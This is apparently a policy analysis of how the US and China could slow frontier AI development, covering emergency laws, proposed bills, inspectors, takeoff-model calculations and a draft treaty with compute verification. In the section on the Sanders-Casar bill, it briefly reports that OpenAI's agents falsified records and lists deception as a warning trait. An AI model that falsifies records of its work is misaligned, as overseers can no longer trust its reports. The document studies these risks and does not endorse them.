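In August the AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could require companies to pace AI "today with essentially no further preparation". A reader of the proposal replied that agencies have only the powers Congress gave them, and that no statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. The president would have to rely on a general emergency law, probably the Defense Production Act or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

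The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. One objection is that the Act is a tool for making factories produce more, so courts would probably reject its use to make data centres produce less. This objection is strong against a pause that leaves chips idle, but weaker against the example rule, which moves compute from research to customers and so looks more like allocation. But the Act also restricts the president's control of ordinary civilian markets, and a court would ask how serving more chatbot customers helps national defence.

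The government could use the Act more conventionally by placing large priority orders for defensive cybersecurity work, which companies would have to complete before running their own experiments. This would reduce the compute available for research without explicitly capping it. However, the government would have to pay for the work, and companies could buy more chips to replace the lost compute.

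The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or prohibit transactions in an emergency, but the threat has to come largely from outside the United States and the property has to involve a foreign interest. The law might support a ban on renting American chips to foreign laboratories, but it's a poor fit for a danger that comes from an American company's experiments at home.

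In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in February 2026 that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. The ruling is a limited warning against new uses of old emergency laws. All six justices in the majority agreed that a power to regulate imports doesn't include a power to tax them, but only three relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive claims a power of vast economic importance. AI companies would certainly invoke that doctrine, and the other three justices in the majority read the statute narrowly without it. The case doesn't settle whether IEEPA could support a prohibition, which its text does mention.

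An unlawful order can have large effects before a court strikes it down. The government collected tariffs under IEEPA for about a year before it lost in court, and a pacing order that lasted as long would cover two-thirds of an 18-month takeoff. Another reader argues that officials who thought an AI project was about to produce an uncontrollable weapon would stop it, whatever the statutes allowed. They might for a few days or weeks, but companies that expected to win in court would keep their research teams and chips ready. The AI Futures Project's claim is therefore right about what inspectors could start measuring but too optimistic about the law.

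### Passing a new statute

A bill on frontier AI would probably go to several committees in each chamber, and any of their chairs could delay it. It would then need a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, agreement between the chambers on a single text, and the president's signature. After that, Congress would have to fund an agency, which would have to hire staff and write detailed rules. The agency would normally publish a draft, collect and answer comments, and issue a final version, a process that takes 12 to 24 months by one estimate. Companies could then sue, and a court could suspend the rule while it heard the case.

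The reader estimates that all this would take four to six years. If the work started in August 2026, when the AI Futures Project published its proposal, the rule would become enforceable between August 2030 and August 2032. The group's own model, as the reader quotes it, forecasts that AI will automate coding by June 2028.

Other readers answered that Congress moves much faster in a crisis. The record shows that a bill can pass faster then, but there is less evidence that it takes effect faster.

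| Crisis | Law | Time to signature | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid emergency, March 2020 | CARES Act | 14 days | Spent about $2 trillion on relief |
| Lehman Brothers' collapse, September 2008 | Emergency Economic Stabilization Act | 18 days | Let the Treasury buy troubled assets |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | 45 days | Widened the powers of existing agencies |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Aviation and Transportation Security Act | 10 weeks | Created a new agency to screen air passengers |
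| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 8 months | Created a regulator for company auditors |
| Lehman Brothers' collapse, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 22 months | Rebuilt financial regulation |

The fastest laws mostly spent money or extended agencies' existing powers. Dodd-Frank is closer to a full regulatory regime, but it took longer than the reader's figure of 15 months suggests. Banks didn't have to comply with its ban on speculative trading until July 2015, five years after the president signed it. The aviation law is the best precedent for speed, since the new agency had federal screeners at airports within a year. But airports already had screeners and machines, and few people outside AI companies know how to audit a training cluster.

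The estimate of four to six years also assumes that an agency has to write the rule. Congress could instead put the example rule's limits in the statute and make them binding as soon as the bill is signed. It could also tell the agency to issue temporary rules first and collect comments afterwards. If a bill passed two to eight months after a serious incident, and inspectors took another year to get ready, full enforcement would begin 14 to 20 months after the incident. That is much sooner than four years, but still about as long as takeoff might last. The fast route depends on having a good bill ready, which is why one reader who accepted most of the critic's argument wanted one drafted now.

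The duty to publish safety research could face a separate legal challenge. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising to keep them confidential. But the Court held that the government owed none for data that a company submitted knowing it might be disclosed. A law would therefore be safer if it made publication a condition of permission to run a frontier laboratory, and required it only for work done after the law passed.

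### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It combines an immediate pause, a licensing system and a permanent superintelligence ban. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach that threshold in about three days, so the pause would cover far more than the few most advanced models. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

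Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and work with the State Department on an international ban.

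The bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that match humans or could easily be modified to do so. The bill's narrower wording is better, but it still leaves the department to decide which humans to compare systems with and how to count tasks. A model that beats the average adult on most written tests may be far behind experts in running a laboratory or a company.

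The provisions on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" could reach further than the ban itself. These traits include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with these traits, while Stan reports that its official summary lists self-modification as a warning sign. A strict ban on systems able to deceive people would probably cover models already on sale, since OpenAI's agents falsified records in July. Treating deception as a warning sign would instead let the department ask for tests and repairs first.

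Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which means forcing them out of existence.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November offers what Amodei calls "an early outline" of legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five parts:

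- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or outside organisations they license would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
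- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside inspectors roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help improve later ones.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to block internal training is the biggest change from current law, because it applies to work inside the lab. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for using it, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements, because so little is known about how to measure these risks.

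Pacing is the least settled of the five parts of Amodei's outline. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security, while Lifland prefers caps on research compute. The pacing principle allows either approach, so Congress could adopt Amodei's outline and use the example rule to implement pacing.

Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the federal rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points and adds that liability alone isn't enough. A company can't pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its own value, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. A House discussion draft also relies on outside checks. *Section-by-Section Summary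 Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* includes "independent verification organizations" among its defined terms.

### Inspectors, whistleblowers and penalties

Under the example rule, embedded evaluators would compare the company's compute logs with its chip purchases and electricity use, check what was running on a sample of chips, and question staff about any discrepancies. Amodei proposed such evaluators in September, and Anthropic has since begun working with some.

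Anthropic gives outsiders access voluntarily. One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal points out that a company can cooperate while the findings are harmless and restrict access once an audit threatens its training plans. Another says that companies taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* could redact findings and withdraw. Voluntary access has been useful in showing that outsiders can do the technical work, but inspectors have little power to enforce a limit if the company can end their access.

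Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises Amodei for comparing these evaluators to bank regulators, who are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties. Federal examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Supervisors can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers. A statute could give AI evaluators the same right of entry, require them to report directly to the agency, and make it an offence to hide records from them.

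Supervisors don't always use their legal powers. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An AI law could reduce this problem by making some responses automatic. For example, a company that exceeded its 5% research share in one quarter could lose twice the excess in the next, without an official having to decide whether the violation was serious enough to penalize.

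Whistleblowers are especially useful against hidden compute, because a company can't run a large secret cluster without engineers who know about it. SB 53 already protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. A federal law could also pay them, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving informants 10% to 30% of the money when a tip leads to penalties above $1 million. Long prison sentences may discourage informants who took part in the violation, so the law should offer immunity to those who come forward early.

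A fine deters cheating only if its size, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the profit. If that chance is one in four, SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation deters only cheating that earns less than $250,000. This is a trivial sum for OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €40 billion would be €1.2 billion, which at the same odds would deter cheating worth up to €300 million. The corporate death penalty is severe enough to deter any cheating if imposed, but officials may never impose it on a company whose models run in hospitals and government offices, so smaller penalties that they would use are likely to deter more.

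### How enforcement could go wrong

Capture means a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. It would usually weaken a slowdown, through generous definitions of customer use or easy approval of training runs. The risk is high because most people qualified to inspect a frontier laboratory have worked at one or could earn far more by joining one. Westover's warning about safety cases also applies here. Capture could also slow some companies, if the largest persuaded the agency to adopt audits that smaller rivals couldn't afford. Paying evaluators from a levy on the industry, and barring them for a few years from jobs at the companies they inspected, would help prevent lenient regulation but not audits that favor the largest companies.

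Selective punishment is a danger even if the regulator is independent of industry. A government could block the models of a company it dislikes and ignore the same conduct at another. This isn't a remote possibility, since the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman". Blocking the leading company would slow the frontier for a while, but could speed it up if customers and researchers moved to a less careful rival. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and allowing quick appeals to a court would make favouritism harder.

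The effect of understaffing depends on how Congress writes the law. If companies may proceed unless an inspector objects, having too few inspectors weakens the slowdown. If companies have to wait for approval, a shortage causes longer delays, including for harmless models and safety fixes. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, Congress could turn a temporary pause into an indefinite one by refusing to fund the new department. An administration that disliked the pause could end it early by declaring a small department fully staffed and issuing weak rules.

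## Calculating how much time a rule buys

A company limited to using 5% of its compute for AI R&D doesn't slow to 5% of its former speed, so estimating the delay requires a model of how compute turns into better AI. The economist Gan (2026) presents a simple one in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which follows a single company through takeoff. Gan uses the same model in *Agreements Have a Clock* and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, so agreement among the three papers isn't independent evidence that the model is right.

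### The takeoff model

The model measures capability on a scale from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. Capability rises each month by

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε, where φ(F) = θe^(ρF)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Capability | 0 at the start of takeoff, 1 at the end |
| x | Share of the company's compute that does AI R&D | 0.5 at full speed |
| K | The company's compute, relative to the start of takeoff | Doubles every six months from 1 |
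| ε | How strongly the pace responds to research compute | 0.5 |
| φ(F) | How fast research goes, for given compute, when a model of capability F helps with it | Rises with F |
| θ | The value of φ at the start | 0.017463 per month |
| ρ | How much better models speed up research | ln 10 (about 2.3), which means tenfold over takeoff |

With an ε of 0.5, the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the pace. At the start, capability rises by about 1.2% of the scale each month. By the end, better models make research ten times as fast as it was at the start, and more compute makes it almost three times as fast again, for a combined speedup of 28 times. The first half of the scale therefore takes 15 months and the second half takes only three.

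*Agreements Have a Clock* presents these values as a scenario, not as estimates. Gan chose θ so that takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months. The AI Futures Project uses that length in a worked example but is highly uncertain about the true figure. The model can therefore show how much a rule would prolong a takeoff of a given length, but not how long takeoff will last.

If the research share stays constant, takeoff ends in the month T that satisfies

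2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 / √(x/0.5)

The left side doubles every 12 months because the square root of compute does. The number 1.83 stands for the total research that takeoff requires. It equals 2^(18/12) − 1, so a share of 0.5 gives the expected 18 months.

### What the example rule buys

The figures below are this report's own calculations with Gan's equation and values, except where the text names a source.

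The example rule's effective research share is 10%, half of which is assumed spillover from safety research. Dividing 1.83 by the square root of 0.1/0.5, or 0.447, gives 4.09. T is then 12 times the base-2 logarithm of 5.09, or about 28 months, which is a delay of 10 months.

This is a modest result for a rule that removes four-fifths of research compute. One reason is that the pace of research depends on the square root of research compute, so the rule leaves it at 45% of full speed for a given model and total amount of compute. The other is that the company's compute keeps growing, and after 14 months 10% of it is as much as 50% was at the start.

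Freezing the company's total compute at its starting level, with no limit on research, would make takeoff last about 32 months. Combining the freeze with the example rule would make it last about 71 months, because the company could no longer increase its research compute by expanding its total. A law capping research compute at a fixed 10% of the starting total would slow research by the same amount while letting the company add chips for customers.

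| Policy | Takeoff ends in month | Delay in months | Months from halfway to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18.0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 12-month pause at the start | 23.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Only models nine months old may do AI R&D | 25.6 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Example rule | 28.2 | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| 12-month pause at the halfway point | 28.6 | 10.6 | 12 paused, then 1.5 |
| Frozen compute | 31.7 | 13.7 | 7.6 |
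| Example rule and nine-month-old models | 36 | 18 | 7 |
| Example rule and frozen compute | 70.8 | 52.8 | 17.0 |

The decimals make the rows easier to compare, but they are not forecasts. The calculation for the model-age rule follows the method of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, replacing the newest model in the equation with the one from nine months earlier. In that paper, a 12-month delay requires an age limit of 21 months, so each extra month of age adds less delay than the one before.

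The last column is the one I would expect lawmakers to overlook, if the table only gave them total delays.

The example rule adds ten months in total, but less than one of them comes after the halfway point. The model-age rule adds less time overall but doubles the length of the second half. Shrinking the research share as models improve could lengthen the second half under the example rule. For that half to last six months, though, the effective share would have to fall from 10% to about 3% at the halfway point. That is less than the assumed spillover from safety research alone, so cutting the share for AI R&D to zero wouldn't be enough.

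The size of the spillover from safety research to capabilities is a guess, and the delay depends heavily on it. With no spillover, the example rule would delay the end of takeoff by 15 months. If safety research advanced capabilities as much as another 10% of compute would, the delay would be seven months. Inspectors who keep capability work out of the safety share could therefore add as much time as a sizeable change in the rule's percentages.

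### Compute overhang

A 12-month pause at the start of takeoff delays its end by only five months. The company's compute quadruples during the pause. Because of this compute overhang, research resumes at twice the speed it would have had, and the company makes up seven of the lost months.

The same pause at the halfway point, in month 15, delays the end by 10.6 months. The extra chips speed up research just as much, but only three months of research remain for them to shorten. The late pause has a serious drawback, because once it ends, the company covers the second half of the scale in about six weeks instead of three months. The people overseeing the models would then have less time to react to each new one than they would without any law.

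The earlier example of an 18-month pause just before takeoff assumed that takeoff would still last 18 months afterwards. With overhang from compute growing at Gan's rate, takeoff would last less than nine months and end around March 2030 instead of January 2031.

A law can prevent this by limiting research when the pause ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that after a year of growth, one-eighth of the company's compute equals half of what it had a year earlier. If the company resumed research with that one-eighth and let the amount grow at the usual rate, it would follow its original path exactly a year late, so the pause would gain the full 12 months. The rest of the new compute could go to safety research or customers.

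All of this assumes that companies keep buying chips at the same rate during a pause. That is reasonable for the first year, since Gan cites a frontier company that buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments. In a longer pause, investors might doubt that the company would need so many chips, and the overhang would be smaller. Doubling compute every six months is also a fast growth rate. It matches the recent growth of Anthropic's compute spending, which may not continue.

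### The AI Futures Project's projections

The AI Futures Project has a more detailed model of takeoff, and its members generally project longer delays than Gan's equation gives. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay takeoff by about a year. In Gan's equation, the same cap delays the end of takeoff by seven months if a company starts with 50% of its compute on capability research, and by nine months if it starts with 64%, as in Larsen and Dean's example. The starting date probably explains part of the difference. The group's members have median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for when software engineering will be automated, so a cap in January 2027 would also slow progress before takeoff.

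If a new model must wait 60 to 90 days before it may help with AI R&D, Lifland projects a median delay of about two months to the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months to the end of takeoff. These estimates are on the high side because they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They also use the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate is a better check on its arithmetic than on its assumptions. Gan's equation gives a delay of about two and a half months for a two-month wait.

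A rule can delay dangerous capabilities by more than the wait it imposes, because slower research produces the next model later, which slows the research after that. Delaying a single training run has no such effect if other research continues. Lifland projects that the six-week delay Anthropic has announced will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge compute caps about as good as limits on model age, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and an age limit has more effect later. The calculation above supports combining them, since the example rule and the nine-month limit together delay the end by about 18 months, almost exactly the sum of their separate delays.

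### What the delay depends on

Gan assumes the value of ε, and a different value would change the results. The next table varies ε, the growth of compute and the length of takeoff. Each row adjusts θ so that takeoff at full speed still takes 18 months, unless the row gives another length.

| Assumption | Delay from the example rule | Delay from a 12-month pause at the start | Delay from the example rule and frozen compute |
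|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's values | 10 months | 5 months | 53 months |
| ε = 0.25, compute matters less | 6 | 8 | 17 |
| ε = 1, compute matters more | 13 | 3 | 285 |
| Compute doubles every 12 months | 14 | 8 | 35 |
| Takeoff lasts 9 months at full speed | 7 | 8 | 17 |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed | 13 | 2 | 235 |

The delay from the example rule stays between 6 and 14 months because two effects partly cancel. The more compute matters, the more the cut slows the company, but the more growth in compute helps it. A freeze stops that growth, so there is no offsetting effect, and the delay ranges from under 18 months to more than 20 years. A freeze would probably cause a much longer delay than a proportional cut, but any precise estimate of its length is almost useless.

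The equation also leaves out progress that needs little compute, such as ideas that a researcher can test on a few chips. If half of the full-speed pace came from such ideas and the example rule did not slow them, it would delay the end of takeoff by less than four months instead of ten. If a quarter of the pace came from them, the delay would be six and a half months.

The evidence on algorithms described earlier suggests that algorithmic progress depends fairly strongly on compute, since some of the most valuable improvements help only at large scale and are hard to find with small experiments. But those studies compare methods and models that companies developed while compute was growing. None of them covers a company that lost four-fifths of its research compute and had to choose its experiments more carefully, so the value of ε remains uncertain. Automation should make progress depend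 more on compute, because once AI agents do most of the thinking, they will use chips that count towards the 5%, whereas people need almost no compute to come up with ideas.

Research might instead be limited by judgement. *AI Takeoff* (Bodkin, 2026) modifies the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves slowly at judging whether a result has real value, which is harder to train than scoring well on a test. This moves the end of takeoff from June 2027 to February 2029 without any regulation. That 20-month delay is twice the delay the example rule produces in Gan's equation, so uncertainty about what limits research affects the timeline more than the rule does. If Bodkin is right, there is more time than most of these models imply, but cutting researchers' compute would add less to it.

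The length of takeoff is just as uncertain. *Agreements Have a Clock* reports that the AI Futures Project's published forecasts have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that disagreement about takeoff speed explains much of the dispute over AI policy, because many people who expect very capable AI soon but worry little about it also expect it to transform the world slowly.

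The example rule would make a 9-month takeoff 78% longer but a 36-month takeoff only 35% longer, because a longer takeoff gives compute more time to grow past the limit. The rule therefore adds proportionally more time when institutions have the least time to adapt. A pause at the start adds little time if takeoff is slow. In the 36-month case, a one-year pause delays the end by only two months.

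### Whether late months are worth more

The AI Futures Project prefers extra time late in takeoff, but Gan's results in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* mostly favour extra time early. In that paper, a month of safety research at the usual level reduces all later risk by about 8%, so earlier research lowers risk over a longer period. Waiting also adds risk, because the models already in use can cause a catastrophe in the meantime, and this risk rises as they become more capable. An extra month at the usual level of safety research reduces total risk until about month 16 of an 18-month takeoff. After that, waiting adds more risk than the research removes.

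The paper then looks for the best time to start a 12-month pause in which the company moves its research compute to safety and afterwards repeats its original path. Starting immediately is best and lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 15%. Starting immediately is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff. Month 9 becomes the best time to start only if, in addition, half of what researchers learn from early models stops applying to later ones. Even then, the later start only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%.

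These results depend heavily on how much better models help safety research. In Gan's main scenario, better models make capability research ten times as fast but don't speed up safety research. The AI Futures Project's argument assumes the opposite, that capable models will be very useful for alignment. Tripling the productivity of safety research only partly tests that assumption. It is also doubtful that most lessons from early models will still apply to models that surpass every human expert. Months gained late are probably worth more than Gan's scenario implies, though they should still come before the most dangerous models are running.

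The AI Futures Project itself says early delay can be preferable when a company can't stop thieves from copying its models, because staying longer at a low level of capability limits what they can steal. The example rule's early delay could therefore help a company with poor security, even if its safety researchers would rather have the time later. The nine-month limit on model age may be better for a company with good security, since it provides two more months in the second half of takeoff than the example rule does, though about two and a half months less delay in total.

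## Keeping development from moving abroad

The delays calculated so far apply to American companies. If Chinese companies did not slow down and overtook them, China's progress would determine when takeoff ended, and the United States would have given up its lead for a shorter delay than it expected. A country that is ahead can lose some of its lead without being overtaken, so this objection is much stronger against a long slowdown than a short one.

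### How long the United States could wait

The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are 4 to 8 months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. The second figure is larger because much of China's progress comes from the United States. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and they use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American development stopped, Chinese companies would have less left to copy as they caught up.

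Suppose the gap is 30 points on some scale, and China at first gains 5 points a month, 4 by copying and 1 by its own research. Copying slows as the gap shrinks. When 15 points remain, it adds only 2 points a month, and near the end China has to rely almost entirely on its own research. The first half of the gap takes about four months to close and the second half about eight, so China catches up in about a year, rather than the six months it would take at the initial pace.

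Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* works the same way. The follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from copying, and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that halts. Gan chose the values to match the AI Futures Project's estimates, so the model shows that the two estimates are compatible but doesn't confirm either. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up sooner, about six months after an American pause begins.

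A leader that slows down loses less of its lead than one that stops. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead if it spends at least 0.85% of its compute on capability research and its compute grows as fast as the follower's. The example rule allows 5%, which is enough to stay ahead, although the lead shrinks. If the leader halted when its lead was smallest, the follower could catch up in 4.5 months.

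Freezing compute is far riskier. If Gan's follower is added to the earlier calculation for the example rule with frozen compute, it overtakes the leader after about two and a half years, more than three years before the leader's takeoff would have ended. Most of the 53-month delay in that calculation would therefore require China to slow down too.

A domestic rule would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and steal. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from a foreign government's hackers. If they race to build superhuman AI, China may have it almost immediately afterwards, so slowing down while rapidly improving security could even increase the American lead. The group adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. But American officials would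 need to know how good China's unreleased models are, and they could easily find out too late.

### The race as an argument against safety rules

Some politicians and companies use the AI race to argue against AI regulation in general. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as a national security policy. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If leads disappear that quickly, a country that abandons safety rules gains only a brief advantage and gives up lasting protection against dangerous capabilities that its rivals will soon have too.

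Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, argues that because American companies develop the most capable chips, the US government can help preserve the American lead by restricting China's access to them. This answers Abiri's claim that leads can't last, but it doesn't show that the United States has to give up safety rules, since the government can restrict chip exports and regulate its own companies at the same time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the measures safety advocates want would change the race by perhaps 1% or 2%.

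That estimate doesn't cover a rule that cuts research from 50% to 5% of a company's compute, and Abiri's argument doesn't support such a rule. If leads disappear within months, a country gains little by racing, but it could also slow down alone for only a few months before its rivals caught up.

### Domestic rules that could raise global risk

A rule that makes American AI safer can still increase the risk of a catastrophe worldwide. In Gan's model, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader's models from 75% to 65% if the follower is ignored. But when the follower races, the same ceiling raises the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world from 80% to 97%.

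| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if the danger ends when one country finishes takeoff | Chance if it lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% research and 25% safety, as in the example rule | 41% | 86% |
| Limit on the age of models used for AI R&D | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

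The ceiling and the age limit do badly because they slow AI late in takeoff, which is also why they looked attractive earlier. The follower catches up while both countries have very capable models, so there are two sources of danger for longer. The follower's models are also less safe, because Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate. The example rule spreads its delay more evenly and greatly increases safety research.

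The increase in risk depends on the assumption that the first country to finish takeoff can end the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening to stop it. If it can't, no policy in the table brings the risk below 86%, and the ceiling is no worse than full speed. Making the follower safer then matters much more. With a research share of 7.7%, the risk is 90%, but it falls to 35% if the follower also adopts half of the leader's progress in safety. These figures come from a scenario that starts with very high risk, so the comparisons are more useful than the percentages. The comparisons are a good reason to publish safety research even when the United States regulates alone.

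### A treaty to stop frontier training

An agreement with China would remove the main limit on how long a slowdown could last. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic rules can delay AI progress by about a year at most, while an international agreement could delay it by years or even decades. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, have drafted a treaty meant to last until researchers can build superintelligence safely.

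The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, where either could veto a decision. Members would press other countries to join by offering access to AI infrastructure or threatening sanctions.

Each country in the treaty would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) and put it in a facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Companies could keep their data centres and continue to run existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the treaty.

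The treaty bans any training run above 10^24 operations, which the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach in about seven hours. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who check that the company uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Companies also can't use more than 10^23 operations to improve a model they trained before the treaty.

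Better algorithms would weaken these thresholds, as they would any cap on training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, then in a little over four years a training run that needs no permission could produce a model as capable as one trained at the upper threshold today. The treaty therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into more efficient AI chips. Scientists could still work on specific uses, such as diagnosing diseases.

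Enforcement is the weakest part of the draft. A country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, but only after the Executive Council had unanimously approved the inspection. The United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites, so each would have to rely heavily on its intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. If a country continued to build superintelligence, others could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate, but a nuclear power might break that promise if a missile hit one of its data centres.

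Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for the full treaty today. They propose starting with measures to build confidence and adding restrictions in stages.

### Plan A

Plan A would let AI improve for several more years before pausing it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the text, and *Agreements Have a Clock* describe the main steps:

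1. In 2029 the two countries agree not to race to superintelligence. They declare their compute and take joint control of the supply of new chips.
2. Inspectors trace existing chips through power use and sales records. The countries move these chips to data centres that both sides can audit, and companies may train models only there.
3. Companies make their AI research public. In the early 2030s, both governments raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate.
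4. In 2035 development pauses at the level of the best human experts. Companies use these models, under heavy guard, to work on alignment and other problems.
5. In 2040 development resumes, if the alignment work has succeeded.

China might agree to the pause because it is behind, and a tie would be better than losing. The pause is fairly short because agreements between rivals often collapse. According to Astral Codex Ten, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Russia and the United States let their last treaty limiting nuclear weapons expire in 2026.

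The planners expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips and calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. Gan's equation gives a similar result, about 15 years to complete takeoff, for a project that has 1.5% of the compute in the model and never gets more chips. If the project's hidden stock doubled every six months, it would need only three and a half years. Controlling new chips is therefore at least as important as finding the last of the existing ones.

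The AI Futures Project's plan differs most sharply from Scher's treaty in making research public. The AI Futures Project thinks openness would make cheating easier to notice and, as under the example rule, discourage capability research. One reader of its announcement objected that researchers might then discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Another replied that secrecy is also dangerous, because if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other finding out. A third thought this scenario unlikely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, openness looks reasonable, but a single method that doesn't depend on scale could be enough to defeat the plan.

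### Checking compliance

Inspectors have to establish where the chips are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone is doing forbidden research. Large sites are the easiest to find. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips uses too much power to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Sites with fewer than about 100 chips are much harder to detect.

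Inspectors could check how chips are being used by installing cameras, measuring power use and rerunning some of the work that a company had declared. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With current methods, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so slower cables would let a company serve customers but not train a large model. Astral Codex Ten estimates that suitable monitoring equipment is one to two years away. The AI Futures Project warns that without it, countries might have to temporarily shut down most of their AI chips to reassure each other.

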